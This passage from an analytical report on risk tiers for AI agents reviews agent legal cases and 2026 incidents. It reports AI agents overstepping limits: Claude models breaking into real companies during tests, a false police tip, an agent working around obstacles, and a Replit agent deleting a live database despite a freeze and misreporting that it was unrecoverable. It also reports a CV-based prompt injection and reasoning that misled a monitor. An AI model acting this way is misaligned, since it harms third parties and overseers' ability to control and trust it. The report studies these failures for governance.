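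On 4 August it cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
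4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. Because the same law also carries criminal penalties, the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in Power Ventures, by contrast, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Cooley adds that the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

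Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This latest ruling concerns only the temporary order, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The August decision doesn't give agents a right to enter websites. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. So a site may forbid agents in its terms and try to block them, but Amazon has so far failed to show that an agent's developer breaks the hacking laws by ignoring the ban.

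The result also depends on where the browser runs. If C's browser runs on the firm's own computer, the browser's developer is in much the same position as Perplexity. If it runs on the developer's servers and contacts websites from there, Cooley's analysis suggests a greater risk that the developer is the one gaining access. Both versions could take the same actions and lose the same amount of money, so where the browser runs would be a poor basis for a risk tier.

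### Amazon turns to its contract terms

Amazon changed its approach in September. On the 20th it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse's users saw a notice saying an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The August decision rests on what those servers do, so new evidence about them could matter a good deal.

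An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which is expected to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords, because it uses them from secure storage.

Sites usually turn away automated visitors with robots.txt, a file that lists the programs they want to keep out. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that this didn't work against Muse, which gave no name to list. Amazon still blocked Muse, so a large company can evidently detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, but a small supplier whose website C visits probably can't.

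Relying on contract terms moves the risk from the developer to the customer. If the firm let C buy printer paper on Amazon, the firm, not the developer, would be breaking the terms and could lose its account. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, writes in a comment on McCarthy's article that people could get into serious trouble without knowing it if every site's ban on agents had legal force. But he also notes that Amazon made its wishes perfectly clear, and that sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

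Amazon's demand for identification is more reasonable than its demand for a veto. A shop that knows an order came from an agent can ask the customer to confirm it, or check its product pages for hidden instructions. At present, though, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so developers have good reason not to identify their agents.

### Strengths and weaknesses of control by the owner

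Checks by the interface's owner have a practical advantage over most risk tiers because they work at the moment of the action. If an administrator raises B's limit, the bank will still apply its own check to the next payment, even if no one has updated the firm's risk assessment. The owner also often bears part of the loss. A bank that lets through too much fraud pays for some of it and may lose the right to use the higher exemption limits.

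But the owner of an interface sees only what happens through that interface. Suppose a hidden instruction makes C copy a contract from the firm's email into a form on another website. The email service's owner sees a logged-in user reading a message, and the website's owner sees a visitor filling in a form. Only the firm or the agent's own software can track both steps, so a hazard analysis of tool calls has to start with one of them.

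The owner usually doesn't know the agent's purpose either. Google may ask about the purpose when it reviews an app, but after that it sees only requests to read messages. The screening agent would look harmless, although it may decide who gets a job. An applicant could also manipulate the agent without making it exceed its permissions. Educated Guesswork describes an applicant who begins a CV with the words "very highly, like 10/10", so that a model asked to rate the candidate treats them as part of its instructions. No permission class would catch this, and the email service has no stake in who gets hired.

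Another problem is that the owner may have commercial reasons to block an agent. In May 2026 Amazon began offering US customers its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). It also sells sponsored places in search results, which a rival's agent can skip. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but it would have a reason to block Comet and Muse even if both were safe.

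EU payment law has a compromise for a similar conflict. Under the second Payment Services Directive, licensed companies may start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, even if they compete with the bank. They have to identify themselves to the bank every time. The bank may refuse them only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. A similar rule for shops would give Amazon the identification it wants and require it to give a reason for each refusal. It would also need an authority to license shopping agents, as national financial authorities do for payment companies, and no authority currently has that job.

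## Agents that acted on real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed enough incidents involving agents to allow a rough test of all the schemes. Most happened while a company was testing its own model. In the most serious ones, the agent gained access to systems that its developer believed it could not access, so an assessor who trusted the developer's description would have rated the agent's risk too low.

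### Cybersecurity tests that reached the internet

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. A longer report in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident from January. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

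Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve secret information from a target computer in a made-up scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all four exercises, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard for such tests. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

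| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
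| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident, which was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

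Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

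Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. That point is more useful for setting a risk tier, because an assessor can test a network barrier in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how reckless the model could be.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes new monitoring, better-protected test environments and requirements for outside partners. The company's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, according to its September report. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. A firm that uses one model to check another should therefore test whether the checked model's reasoning can mislead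 the checker.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents independently.

### Tests by other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem without any configuration error. It gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer turns on internet access by default.

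OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model used logins that it took to be within the scope of the test. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model also misjudged which systems it was allowed to attack.

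### A false tip to the police

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

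Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

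The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The word "destructive" doesn't cover a false tip or a payment, because each adds a record and destroys nothing. The MCP labels have the same problem. A better rule would have prohibited sending anything to anyone, and software outside the model could have enforced it.

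The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude also ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effect.

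Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### A deleted database

The best-known case from ordinary commercial use happened a year earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

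Lemkin was working with the agent directly and soon discovered the loss. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

The freeze existed only in the agent's instructions, like a payment limit that invoice agent B's software doesn't enforce. Lemkin's case also shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on the agent to judge whether an action can be reversed. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a recoverable mistake might have become permanent.

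### Stated and actual access

The table compares the cases with the most detail. "On paper" means what the instructions or the developer's description would have told an assessor.

| Case | Stated purpose | Autonomy | Access on paper | Actual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four tests | Solve a simulated hacking exercise | High: many hours without a person | A closed test network | The open internet |
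| AISI's test | Solve a simulated hacking exercise | High | A test network and the internet | The same |
| Police tip | Try out sample tasks on web pages | High | Web pages, without logins, purchases or destructive submissions | Any form that an anonymous visitor can send |
| Replit | Build an app | Low on paper: no changes without permission | Nothing it could change during the freeze | The live database, including the power to delete it |

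In every case except AISI's, the agent had more access than described. Anthropic was wrong about its own network, which a technical check would have revealed. In the police and Replit cases, the developer or user had only told the agent what not to do, and the software still allowed it to do all of those things.

Under the Recursive Governance formula, internet access can move the same model, with the same instructions and task, from the lowest risk tier to the highest. The ratings here are rough judgements. An assessor who believed that one of Anthropic's hacking tests was sealed off might give it an impact of 1, an autonomy of 5 and a tool risk of 2.5 for reversible changes. The score would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4, well within the lowest tier. With the internet connected, the impact might be 10 and the tool risk 5, with autonomy unchanged. The score would then be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 =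 32, which is in the highest tier.

Singapore's framework has the same weakness, since it treats a sandbox as a sign of lower risk. The drone rules are better on this point, because many safeguards don't count until the operator has evidence that they work.

### Which criteria would have given a warning

Tiering by autonomy would have placed all the test agents in a high tier, because they worked for long periods without approval. TrustX puts any agent at the highest autonomy level in its top tier, so it would have included them even if the assessor believed that the network was closed. But Anthropic's first search of 141,000 runs found only six that had entered outside systems, and most of the others were presumably about as autonomous, so TrustX would have put them in the top tier too. An organisation that applied the strictest controls to every such run would have checked a great many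 runs for each one that entered an outside system.

An assessor who rated the Replit agent only by its autonomy would probably have missed the risk, because the agent was supposed to wait for permission. The assessor would also have had to ask what enforced that requirement.

Access is a much better basis for assigning tiers if the assessor tests it, as AISI's results suggest. When Mythos 5 definitely had internet access, it went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%). That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,000, which covers many models and many runs in which the agent may never have tried to connect. Still, it is a good reason to put any hacking agent with a live internet connection in a high tier, whatever its instructions.

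Assigning risk tiers by task gives mixed results. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include hacking exercises, trying out web pages or building apps, so classifying by intended purpose would not have flagged any agent in the table. A list written by security engineers would certainly include attacking computers, so it would have covered the cybersecurity tests. It is hard to imagine a list that would have covered the police tip, because the agent chose that task itself after arriving on the page.

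The impact score depends on which harms the assessor foresees. For the web page test, an assessor who trusted the ban on purchases and logins might have set impact at 3, which gives a Recursive Governance score of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 and the lowest tier. The formula counts only financial and operational harm, so a false lead in a murder case would add little to the score. The tip harmed nobody, but a more plausible one could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

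The police tip is also a problem for tiers based on what a model can do. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and any ranking by capability would put it far below Mythos 5. Capability is a reasonable warning sign for the cybersecurity cases, because breaking into a company takes skill, but filling in a form takes almost none. The EU's extra duties for powerful models are aimed at systems like Mythos 5 and may not cover Haiku 4.5.

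Of the four example agents, invoice agent C is closest to the one that sent the tip. If a supplier's website had a form for reporting fraud, C could use it to submit an accusation. Invoice agent B could not do this even with a much more capable model, because it has no tool for submitting forms.

### Why a few incidents are a weak test

These cases are too few to show how often any kind of agent causes harm. Most come from the companies' own disclosures, and a company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic appears often here partly because it has published a lot.

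The hacking exercises were also unlike ordinary use, because the models were told to attack computers and ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says that its product safeguards would have blocked most of it. That seems plausible for break-ins, but it is less reassuring about form submissions and deleted data, which can happen without hacking instructions, as Lemkin's case shows.

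Judging the schemes afterwards also makes access look decisive, because people chose to investigate cases in which an agent got somewhere it shouldn't have. The reports leave out agents that had equally broad access and did nothing wrong, and they would also leave out a screening agent that quietly ranked good applicants last. If unfair rankings were as visible as break-ins, the agent's task would probably look like the better criterion.

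### Questions from regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in a news report on Euronext. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

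By 9 October the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Also on 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models that escape control.

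In November it asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices
- whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor

These are sensible questions, but the Commission is relying largely on the companies to answer them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups make the same complaint about the Act's strictest duties and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. The test incidents support that request, because Anthropic itself was wrong about what its models could reach.

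The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies to tests at all. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the tests fall under the Act's research exemption, which covers research and testing before a model goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could reply that a test on the open internet is a real-world test, while the companies could say that they never meant to run one. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. The exemption seems even less likely to cover the police tip, because Anthropic was already selling Haiku 4.5.

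On 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open formal investigations before the end of the month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).
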